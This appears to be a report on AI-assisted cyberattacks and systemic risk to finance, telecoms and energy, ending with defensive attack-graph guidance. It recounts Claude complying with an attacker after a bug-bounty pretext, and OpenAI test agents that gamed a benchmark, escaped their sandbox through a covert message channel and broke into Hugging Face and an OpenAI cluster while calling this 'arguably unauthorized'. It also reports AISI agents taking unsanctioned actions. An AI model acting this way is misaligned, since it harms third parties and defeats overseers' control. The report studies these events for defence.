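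Claude's safeguards slowed the attacker but did not stop them. Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. The attacker claimed to be working on a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to find security flaws in its systems.

Expert Insights lists familiar weaknesses: unpatched systems, weak credentials and poor separation between parts of the networks. Prompt patching and a second login factor would probably have closed many of the ways in, and internal barriers would have limited what the attacker could reach from any one of them.

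Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the breach when it found the attacker's material exposed online, including long conversations with Claude. Gambit had a commercial reason to seek attention. It published the research alongside an announcement of $61 million in funding, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). But the evidence does not depend on Gambit alone, because Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, and the industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the operation.

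#### The attempt on a water utility's control systems

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines one victim in particular, a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. It reports that the attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the operational technology and identified it as a valuable target. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it.

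Claude then researched the product, made a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the control systems.

This part of the Mexican case matters most to operators of physical infrastructure, many of whom have benefited from ordinary data thieves not knowing what an industrial gateway was or why it mattered. Claude supplied that knowledge within hours. The login page required only a single password, so a default or reused one might have let the attacker in.

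Dragos is nonetheless sceptical about the larger claims. It says that attackers are not currently using AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and that the models provided no new ways to attack industrial equipment. Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, also argues that prevention is not enough and that operators need such monitoring. Prevention worked in this case, but the defence was thin because it depended on one password.

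### What 832 banned accounts show

Famous incidents are a poor guide to what most attackers do with AI. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to the ATT&CK catalogue, which yielded 13,873 observed actions across all 14 tactics in the version then current.

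The most common tactic, found in 84.4% of accounts, was defence evasion, which covers anything an attacker does to avoid detection. Within that tactic, 64.7% of accounts used Claude to disguise code or files, and about 55% used it to bypass, disable or tamper with security tools. Many accounts (69%) also used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware.

Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement. Most of the attackers used it to prepare, and either did the work inside the victim's network themselves or never reached that stage.

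Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Requests to discover accounts inside a network became more common, while requests for help with phishing (tricking people into giving up logins or opening harmful files) became less common.

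Lateral movement was the best single sign of a high-risk account. Accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts studied. The number of techniques an account used was a weak sign of risk. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The espionage group differed in having built software around the model that let it carry out one stage after another. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK had no entry for this, so a defender who only counts techniques could miss the most dangerous intruder.

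The percentages describe only the accounts Anthropic caught, not attackers in general. The study leaves out banned accounts whose activity Anthropic could not describe in enough detail. It would also miss anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer, and it probably under-represents careful attackers. Anthropic designed the risk score itself and used Claude to grade part of it. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk.

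### How the method spread in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that criminals and lone activists were using the same method as the 2025 spies. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Some attackers built their own software for running agents, and others downloaded free frameworks that do much the same.

Several cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One of them broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. In another case, the attackers started with one stolen developer token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours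 later.

A French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 political parties, media organisations and related bodies, and broke into at least 14 of them. An operation of that size would have needed a team a few years ago.

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic says a human directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. An AI's autonomy is therefore a poor measure of the harm. It mainly affects how many victims one person can attack.

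Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models or on Claude Fable, and credits their safeguards. It may have missed some misuse. But if Anthropic is right, the attackers in these cases used weaker models than the ones that did best in the tests, and the record so far provides little evidence of what criminals could do with the strongest models.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

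In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were working on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, with reduced safeguards. An unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the damage.

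OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents could reach an internal service for installing software packages. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another there, and that flaws in the service let them reach the internet.

- **12 May:** During training, an agent left the first message, asking others for a missing file.
- **26 May:** An agent reached the internet through the package service.
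- **4 July:** Heavy agent activity knocked the service out. OpenAI's security team opened an investigation the next day, closed one route, and rebuilt the service.
- **8 July:** Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board.
- **10 July:** An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and shared them.
- **11–12 July:** Agents exploited two zero-days in Hugging Face's systems, ran commands on its servers and collected further credentials.
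- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- **19 July:** An OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data.

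#### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Among ExploitGym's 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents that could not find a solution searched for one online, which led them to Hugging Face.

Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by other means. But some had read the published benchmark, which also checks that the exploit uses the assigned vulnerability, and they told the others that the flag alone would not be enough. OpenAI's internal version did not make that check, so the days the agents spent breaking into another company did not raise their scores.

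In its written reasoning, one agent described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", but the group carried on. OpenAI found that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made this behaviour more likely.

The agents' motive matters to banks and telecommunications operators because it changes which organisations are likely targets. Security planning usually starts with who would want to attack and what they would gain. Agents targeted Hugging Face because they believed it held the answers to a test. An organisation that uses agents internally faces a similar risk if it gives them difficult tasks, broad access and no acceptable way to give up.

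#### Missed signs and outside checks

An internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the July security response did not know how significant these were. OpenAI fixed the package service and then restarted the tests. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did.

Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and it advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident.

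The evidence for this case is better than for any other in the table. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, and Hugging Face, the victim, have both published accounts, and the security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI's investigation. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings in May and most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

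### AISI's own incident

Something similar happened a few days later at AISI, which was running agents on two cyber challenges between 25 and 28 July. Some of the agents targeted real people and organisations. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and it had switched off some of their safety filters, Cyber Daily reported.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper, as quoted in Willison (2026). The agents did leave traces on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and interacted with its users. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the material and notify those users.

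AISI had made the challenges very hard, and configuration mistakes made some of them harder still, so agents wrongly concluded that no permitted solution existed. This resembles what happened with the unsolved tasks at OpenAI, but it only partly explains the agents' behaviour. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI as saying that in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

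In October, AISI published a follow-up on why the model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or a service that others rely on. In September, it had reported that GPT-6 Astra did this without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

AISI urges caution in interpreting its incident, partly because its own design choices contributed to it. The models were also not commercially available in the configurations it tested, so a bank is unlikely to face an agent in exactly that state. But these were not isolated events. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions,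 escaped test environments or faked results. Not all 44 were break-ins, and faking a result is much less serious than attacking a company.

### How much of this is new

AI appears to have changed little about how breaches happen. Most still depend on weak or stolen logins and on known, unpatched flaws. The cases of deliberate misuse largely support this. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its September report relied on an entirely novel technique, and lists stolen credentials, unpatched equipment, exposed services and phishing among the methods. Dragos says much the same about the Mexican case. An organisation that has neglected these basics will gain more from fixing them than from buying a product marketed as a defence against AI attackers.

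The sceptical view is weaker on new vulnerabilities, because familiar techniques can still exploit flaws that nobody knew about. One Chinese-speaking group in the September report used Claude to search network equipment for vulnerabilities continuously, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. OpenAI's agents used two real zero-days against Hugging Face, which no patch could have stopped. But that intrusion also involved credentials that people had left exposed online, so better handling of credentials might have made it harder.

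The effort an attack takes has changed more than the methods. Attackers can now use agents to follow up minor leads with little effort, as one who knew nothing about water systems did with Claude in Monterrey. Old weaknesses have therefore become more dangerous, even where the techniques are the same.

### Banks, telecommunications and energy

The cases above include little confirmed harm to these three sectors, mostly stolen data. No AI agent in these cases moved money inside a bank, interrupted a telephone network or cut off electricity.

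Financial institutions were among the targets of the 2025 espionage campaign, but Anthropic did not report a successful intrusion at one. The early Mexican count included a financial institution, but later counts did not. The evidence is firmer for attacks on companies connected to banks. ShinyHunters affiliates took millions of payment-card records from a technology provider. A Russian-speaking criminal with a history of attacking financial technology and hotel-booking platforms stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data.

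Anthropic found about 400,000 records from a telephone or internet provider, including bank account details, in a criminal's searchable collection of French data. Anthropic does not say who originally stole the records or whether AI was involved in the theft.

The energy case comes closest to physical effects. According to Anthropic, attackers who had broken into an energy company claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic does not report that they used this ability.

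The public record probably misses some incidents. Companies do not always disclose breaches, and a victim may be unable to tell whether an intruder used an AI model, or which one. Hugging Face recognised an AI agent from its behaviour, but did not know whose it was until OpenAI came forward.

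## Estimating the damage to banks, telecommunications and power

No AI agent is publicly known to have stopped an essential service, so estimates of the damage must draw on how these services work and on past outages and attacks in which AI played no known part.

To stop an essential service, an intruder must reach a system that the service depends on, disable it or make its data unreliable, and keep it that way for longer than the organisation can cope. Multiplying the chances of each step gives the chance of success. Suppose an intruder with a foothold at the invented bank has a 20% chance of reaching the payments database, a 50% chance of corrupting it once there, and a 10% chance of then defeating the bank's fallback. The foothold would lead to a failed service 1% of the time. A real bank would need to replace these made-up figures with its own estimates.

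The chance that the fallback fails is the easiest figure to get wrong. A bank may base it on accidents such as a failed disk, which don't affect the backup. But an intruder with administrator rights on the payments server may also have them on the backup server. If the fallback fails in 80% of such cases, the result is 8% instead of 1%. Tests like Zero Energy help estimate the chance that an intruder reaches a system, but not the chance that the fallback then fails.

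### Banks and payment systems

When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the banks exchange payment instructions, a clearing system works out what each bank owes, and a settlement system makes the final transfer, often between accounts at the central bank. These shared systems, and similar ones for securities, are called financial market infrastructure. A thief only needs to be able to send transfers from one bank, but an attacker who wants to stop payments across a country has to get into the shared systems, a supplier that many banks use, or a bank so large that others run short of money without its payments.

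When a large bank goes offline, other banks can run short of cash because they use the day's incoming payments to make outgoing ones. For example, a bank might hold €1 billion in ready cash and expect to receive €5 billion and pay out €5.2 billion that day. If a large bank that owes it €2 billion of that incoming money goes offline, the first bank is €1.2 billion short, although it has lost nothing and will get its money when the other bank recovers. It can borrow, sell assets in a hurry or delay its own payments, but a delay passes the shortage on to the next bank.

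A central bank can interrupt this process by lending to sound banks or keeping the settlement system open late, but only if it can tell which banks are sound. The chair of the EU's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, described a case where it could not in *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, an October 2026 speech on the Financial Stability Board's website. Customers are withdrawing money from a bank while a cyber incident has made its data unreliable, so nobody knows how much cash it has left. The bank may deteriorate further if the authorities wait for good data, but if they act at once they may close a bank that could have survived. Corrupted records can therefore do more harm than an outage of the same length.

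Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a bank is late with payments because of a technical fault or because it is running out of money. An operational problem can therefore make customers lose confidence in the bank, and they can move their deposits by phone within minutes.

Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argue that the main danger is the scale of attacks and not new kinds of attack. They describe several channels through which one incident could spread:

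- **Shared technology:** Many institutions run the same operating systems, cloud platforms and open-source components, so one flaw exposes them all at the same time.
- **Concentrated suppliers:** Many also buy critical services from the same few companies. If one of those companies fails, its customers lose the service even if their own systems are sound.
- **Confidence:** Doubts about one institution can spread to others, and AI-generated fraud or false news could make this worse when markets are already under stress.
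- **The wider economy:** Shops, factories and banks use much of the same digital infrastructure, so trouble can pass between finance and other sectors in either direction.

Parts of this have already happened in recent outages. Adrian and colleagues cite failures of the euro area's TARGET settlement services in February 2025 and of Britain's CHAPS payment system in 2023 as technical problems that spread to core markets. On 20 October 2026, according to the Single Resolution Board's chair, a Google Cloud failure in London disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial company Revolut, along with services at several other firms. None of these outages became a financial crisis, but no attacker was trying to prolong them, and the operators could trust their records afterwards.

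#### Three scenarios from the European Systemic Risk Board

*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) is the fullest public attempt to describe something worse, and includes three hypothetical scenarios. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, published it in July.

| Scenario | Attacker | Main targets | Outcome |
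|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual erosion of trust | Organised criminals, some with links to states | Smaller banks, non-bank financial firms and crypto-asset firms | Money moves to larger banks and to other countries |
| Strategic intelligence gathering | Intelligence services of highly capable states | Large banks, central banks and supervisors | Services keep running while secrets leak |
| Coordinated disruption | A hostile state, later joined by criminals and activists | Payment, clearing and settlement systems, and the most important banks | Severe short-term and long-term damage to the financial sector |

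The ESRB assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. It says it wrote them as illustrations, not to imply that any of them is likely or to predict how events would escalate. A bank can use them to test its plans, but not to calculate an expected loss.

In the criminal scenario, much of the harm to banks comes from how people react. Most banks suffer minor direct losses, and only one fails. Non-bank financial firms are hit harder but absorb most of the damage, while some crypto-asset firms go bankrupt. Customers of small banks then move their deposits to large ones as a precaution, and rating agencies downgrade small banks as a group, which raises their borrowing costs. A well-defended small bank could therefore suffer badly without being attacked. This scenario needs the fewest new assumptions, since criminals already use AI agents to steal data from many companies at a time.

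In the espionage scenario, intruders establish themselves in most large banks and financial authorities within three months. The banks notice oddities in their systems but dismiss them as noise. Foreign competitors use the stolen information in tenders and negotiations, and European banks slowly lose market share.

The disruption scenario depends on many things going wrong together. In it, a state uses a powerful model to gain footholds in financial market infrastructure and prepares a disinformation campaign. It attacks early because it fears that the model will leak, then leaks the model itself so that others join in. The ESRB also assumes, but does not demonstrate, that backup arrangements cannot absorb the attack. Anyone with good evidence that these arrangements would work has reason to expect much less damage.

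Both scenarios that involve states also assume that European institutions cannot get comparable models to defend themselves. The ESRB's information ends on 1 June 2026, when developers were offering their strongest cyber models only to selected organisations. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November makes this one-sided advantage less likely, although the model's safeguards may also hinder defenders.

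#### The Financial Stability Board's warning

In August 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and standard-setters, called cyber risk the most immediate concern about the strongest AI models. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, had written to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI might change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across markets, especially because so many firms depend on a few suppliers.

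Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026) reports that Bailey also warned that differences between countries' laws, defences and ability to recover could spread the effects of an incident well beyond the country where it began. The letter gives authorities a reason to prepare, but it describes what AI may do.

The same letter separately warned that investors' heavy borrowing could amplify a fall in markets. The two dangers could coincide. When prices fall, investors who have borrowed must find cash quickly, and they need working payment systems to do it. An outage at that point could force some of them to default, even if it would be only a nuisance in calmer markets.

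### Twenty banks and one supplier

The importance of shared suppliers is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a country has twenty banks, each with a 2% chance of a severe outage in any year. If the outages are independent, the chance that exactly k banks have a severe outage in a given year is C(20, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of twenty. Summing this from k = 10 to k = 20 gives the chance that at least half the banks have a severe outage in the same year, which is about 1.6 in a trillion, or once in more than 600 billion years.

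Now suppose that ten of the banks use the same company to host their payment software. Each year there is a 1% chance that an intruder compromises that company and takes all ten banks down. The chance of ten or more outages in a year is now about 1%, which is around six billion times higher than before.

This can happen without any individual bank becoming riskier. If the supplier accounts for half of the 2% risk that each of its customers already faced, each bank's risk is still 2%, and the country still averages 0.4 outages a year. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would therefore miss the change.

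Fallbacks help a great deal if they are independent of each other. Suppose each of the ten banks independently has a 50% chance of keeping its payments running without the supplier. The chance of ten or more outages then falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 28,000. If all ten rely on the same fallback, which also works half the time, the chance falls only to 1 in 200.

These figures are invented, and real dependence is rarely so complete. A supplier's customers may use different products or versions, and an intruder may reach only some of them. However, very large correlated outages do occur, even without an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused one that cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion, according to estimates cited by the ESRB.

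AI agents could also make failures coincide where there is no common supplier. If twenty banks use the same remote-access product, an attacker with one working exploit can have agents try it on all of them in one night. A human team would take longer, which might give the later targets time to install a patch. The ESRB points out that financial stability has relied on successful attacks being rare and seldom overlapping.

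### Telecommunications networks

An intruder who wants to spy on or disrupt a telecommunications operator tries to control its routers, the machines that direct traffic through the network. Chinese state-sponsored hackers have done this on a large scale, and the security industry tracks much of their activity as Salt Typhoon. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory from four US agencies and partners in 12 other countries, dates the operations back to at least 2021.

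The hackers targeted large routers at the core of operators' networks and smaller ones where the operators connect to customers. They often changed the routers' settings so they could return, and used trusted links to get into other networks. A bank with a private connection to a compromised operator may therefore have an attack path that begins outside its own network.

These attacks do not seem to have needed a zero-day. The agencies had not seen one by August 2025, and wrote that the hackers were having considerable success with publicly known vulnerabilities. The attacks would not have needed an AI agent either, but an agent could reduce the work enough for attackers to try similar ones against hundreds of smaller operators.

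#### What long, quiet access gives a spy

The agencies say the stolen data can let Chinese intelligence services identify and track people's communications and movements around the world. Even if spies never hear a conversation, records of who called whom, when and from where could reveal a journalist's source, or show that two banks' chief executives have both started calling the same merger lawyer.

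In *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, Gallagher (2026) reports that Salt Typhoon breached at least nine major American telecommunications and broadband providers, including Verizon and AT&T. The group targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the total at hundreds of companies, presumably because it includes companies other than the largest American providers.

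The damage from such spying grows with time, but an operator cannot measure it in minutes of lost service because customers can still make calls and have no reason to complain. T-Mobile largely avoided a widespread breach because it found the intruders early, but its staff had searched for suspicious activity for months before they went to a data centre and cut the compromised system's cable.

Other operators may find it harder to confirm that an intruder has gone. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a congressional investigation found three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States after federal crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. That does not prove the carrier helped the hackers, since internet traffic crosses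 many networks.

The American government had some warning. In 2022 CISA, its civilian cybersecurity agency, commissioned a report that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the national networks. Gallagher writes that CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the breaches. It is hard to judge whether he is right. One weakness in the report was SS7, an old system that phone networks use to exchange signals. According to a former official, the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but got into the networks by other means. Fixing SS7 alone would not have closed those other routes, though general security standards might have.

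#### From spying to an outage

Someone who controls a router can usually stop it working. But an attacker would have to disable many routers at nearly the same time to cut off a whole country, because operators build alternative routes. Engineers would notice at once and start replacing or resetting the equipment, so a spy would give up years of access for an outage that might last days.

A state preparing for war might accept that exchange. US officials have long suspected another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, of positioning itself for sabotage. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation against government, defence and critical infrastructure networks. DiMolfetta's sources say it also affected utilities and Energy Department facilities.

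A long telecommunications outage would quickly disrupt other sectors. Card terminals and cash machines need a connection to approve transactions, and many banks send login codes by text message. Power companies use mobile and fixed lines to monitor and control unstaffed substations. Phone networks also depend on electricity, because the batteries in their masts eventually run out. A company that plans to direct its recovery by mobile phone should check how long its operator's masts would last in a power cut.

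Attackers can also use a telecommunications service to reach other critical systems. In December 2025, they reached the control systems of a Polish heat and power plant through a private APN, a closed section of a mobile network that companies use to connect their equipment. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), a configuration mistake let any device on the APN communicate with any other. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, believes this was the first real attack of its kind. It found that the same configuration was common in Poland and thinks it is widespread abroad.

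### Power and operational technology

An intruder in a power company's office network can steal emails and customer records, but can't cut the power without reaching the operational technology. This includes programmable logic controllers, which CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* defines as computers that control and monitor industrial equipment. In a well-run company, only a few machines connect the office network to the operational technology. The intruder has to find one, get a login for it, and then work out what the equipment on the other side does.

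AI agents can help with each of these steps. Claude found the connecting server at the Monterrey water utility but could not guess its password. An agent has completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on a power plant, in some attempts. Neither case shows what it would take to stop a real plant.

Poland's experience is better evidence of the possible damage. On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers tried to sabotage at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The attack on the smaller plant through the private APN was part of the same campaign.

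| Target | What the attackers achieved | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Wrecked control equipment, so grid operators lost contact with the sites | None, because the farms went on generating |
| Large plant heating nearly half a million customers | Spent months in its network, then tried to erase its data, but security software blocked them | None |
| Smaller plant heating 50,000 residents | Shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system | No loss of heat, because staff responded quickly |

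The attackers therefore stopped a generator but did not cut off people's heating. They also had enough access to interrupt generation at the wind and solar farms. According to analyses that CERT Polska cites, losing all 30 would not have destabilised the national grid. Grids keep spare capacity because power stations also fail by accident. To cause a wide blackout, an attacker would need to remove more power than the reserves can replace, or interfere with the substations and lines that carry it.

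The attack was technically uneven. The sabotage at the farms' substations was at least partly automated and went through the devices in order of their network addresses. If it failed on one device, it skipped the rest of that part of the network. An AI agent would probably have investigated the failure and continued. Some operators' computers also survived because they had a different administrator password from the one the attackers knew, and the attackers failed to guess it.

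#### Why old equipment helps and hinders both sides

Industrial controllers can stay in service for decades, often longer than their makers support them, and some operators have no patch to install. Installing a patch may require a shutdown, and engineers then have to check that the equipment still behaves correctly, so many operators wait for planned maintenance. Newer protections may also go unused. Some of the Polish controllers could check whether new software was genuine, but the feature was off by default and no operator had switched it on.

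Default passwords are a simpler weakness, and the attackers used them to get into many of the Polish devices. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, which sets out US agencies' lessons from the attack, notes that this problem is not limited to particular manufacturers.

The age and variety of the equipment also make an attack harder. The attackers in Poland needed different methods for different makes of device. Two plants may use the same controller for different jobs, so a command that stops a pump in one could do nothing important in the other. An intruder who wants a particular physical effect has to understand the plant as well as its computers. Safety systems or operators may still prevent that effect.

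This protection is weaker against AI than against people. Adrian and colleagues consider AI less effective against custom-built systems, but warn that advanced models can find flaws in old software written in languages that few human attackers know. A model can also supply the industrial knowledge an intruder lacks, as Claude did in Monterrey.

In August 2026 the NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated attack scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to study Siemens controllers at American energy, water and manufacturing sites. Many of the devices ran out-of-service software, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI-backed campaign targets vulnerable Siemens S7 devices* (2026). NSA, CISA and FBI's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) says attackers are also targeting other makers' controllers. So far the hackers have mainly done reconnaissance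 and testing on the Siemens devices, with no confirmed destruction, according to Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*.

A different campaign, described in FBI, CISA and NSA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), has caused real disruption. Several American organisations suffered interrupted operations and financial losses, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Agencies Warn of Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploiting Internet-Facing Operational Technology Devices*. The law firm does not attribute that damage to AI. It advises finding controllers exposed to the internet and disconnecting or securing them, which would help against either campaign.

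### How far the damage could spread

The ESRB treats the new models as a source of systemic risk, meaning that attacks could impair the whole financial system and not just several of its members. The Financial Stability Board and the IMF share this concern. The record so far is somewhat reassuring, since the ESRB says most cyber incidents in finance have been local, and none of the incidents described here has caused a financial crisis or a national blackout. But large coordinated attacks needed many skilled people during that period, so the record is a weaker guide to what happens when they do not.

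One argument for expecting less damage is that a settlement system or a bank's central ledger often runs on software no outsider has seen, so an agent cannot have learned its flaws from public sources. This probably slows an attack on the software itself, but it does much less to protect the ordinary Windows machines, administrator accounts and cloud services around it, which an intruder can use to reach the same data. The models that solved Zero Energy also learned how unfamiliar services worked by experimenting on them.

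Manual fallbacks work best where the job is physical and fairly small. Staff at the Polish plant could respond to a stopped turbine on the spot. A bank can handle a few urgent large payments by phone and paper, but it cannot process millions of card transactions that way. How long a fallback lasts matters as much as whether it exists, so an operator needs to test it for as long as a recovery could realistically take.

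Attackers' motives probably limit the damage. A criminal who wants a ransom needs a victim that can pay and a payment system that works. A spy wants the network to keep running. Governments may also hesitate to damage a financial system that their own banks use, or to invite retaliation. For most banks and operators, theft, extortion and long-term spying are therefore more likely than attacks meant to shut them down, and they deserve more of the security budget.

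Attackers' motives are still unreliable protection in the worst cases. The attackers in Poland wanted only to destroy. Criminals can also misjudge their target and take down a supplier without knowing that ten banks depend on it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers even though harming the company was not their goal, and an agent that did the same at a clearing house might corrupt records without anyone intending it.

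## Mapping and cutting the attack paths in one's own network

A bank cannot choose who attacks it, but it does decide which of its systems and accounts can reach one another. An attack graph is a map of those connections as an intruder could use them. Defenders draw one to find the places where removing a little access would close many attack paths. The work has six steps:

1. List every system, account and supplier connection.
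2. Name the few assets that must not fall.
3. Draw the attack graph from the possible entry points to those assets.
4. Find the choke points.
5. Remove the access that the paths depend on.
6. Test again, and repeat when the network changes.

### Listing systems and choosing what to protect

A map can show an attack path only if someone has listed the systems and accounts along it. In *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share security information, recommends a real-time inventory that includes connections between business units, suppliers and AI providers. Firms should update it whenever they add a system or supplier, not only at periodic reviews.

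Many accounts belong to programs rather than people. FS-ISAC tells firms to list these too, along with the keys and tokens programs use to log in to one another.

Supplier connections are easy to miss because part of the path lies in someone else's network. The attackers who stopped a turbine at the smaller Polish heat and power plant got in through a private section of a mobile network, which might not have appeared on a list of the plant's own computers.

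The next step is to name the most important assets. A bank would probably choose its payments database, the system that approves large transfers, its backups and the directory that controls employees' accounts, since anyone who controls the directory can usually grant themselves access to the rest. A telecommunications operator might choose the machines that configure its core routers, and a power company the ones that connect its office network to the operational technology. The list has to be short, because if a bank names 400 critical systems, nearly every connection leads to one of them and the map no longer helps anyone decide which connections to remove first.

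### From a list of flaws to a map of access

Each point on an attack graph is a system or an account, and each arrow is a move an intruder could make from one to another. The move may rely on a software flaw, a stolen password or a permission that works as intended. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) argues that counting vulnerabilities cannot show how secure a network is, because attackers combine them. Its method assigns likelihoods to the steps and propagates them through the graph.

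A vulnerability scanner checks machines for known flaws and lists them. Identity-based path management starts with who can log in where, which groups each account belongs to, and who is currently logged in. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) described the attack it is meant to stop, called an identity snowball. An intruder takes over one machine, uses the privileges of the people logged in there to get into others, and then does the same with the people logged in on those, so the intruder's reach keeps growing. The Heat-ray system combined attack graphs with machine learning and optimisation to help administrators find which access rights to remove.

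An attack path can exist without any software flaw. Suppose a bank's help desk can reset any employee's password, and one of those employees administers the payments database. Anyone who takes over a help-desk account can then reset the administrator's password and log in as them. A scanner would report nothing, and an auditor reading the help desk's permissions would find them reasonable. The problem appears only when somebody traces the permissions from the help desk to the database. *State of Attack Path Management* (2025), a report from SpecterOps, which sells path-mapping software, separates access graphs from attack graphs for a similar reason.

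A map of identities, in turn, misses software flaws, such as an outdated web server that would let in an outsider. A defender needs one graph that shows how an attacker could use both.

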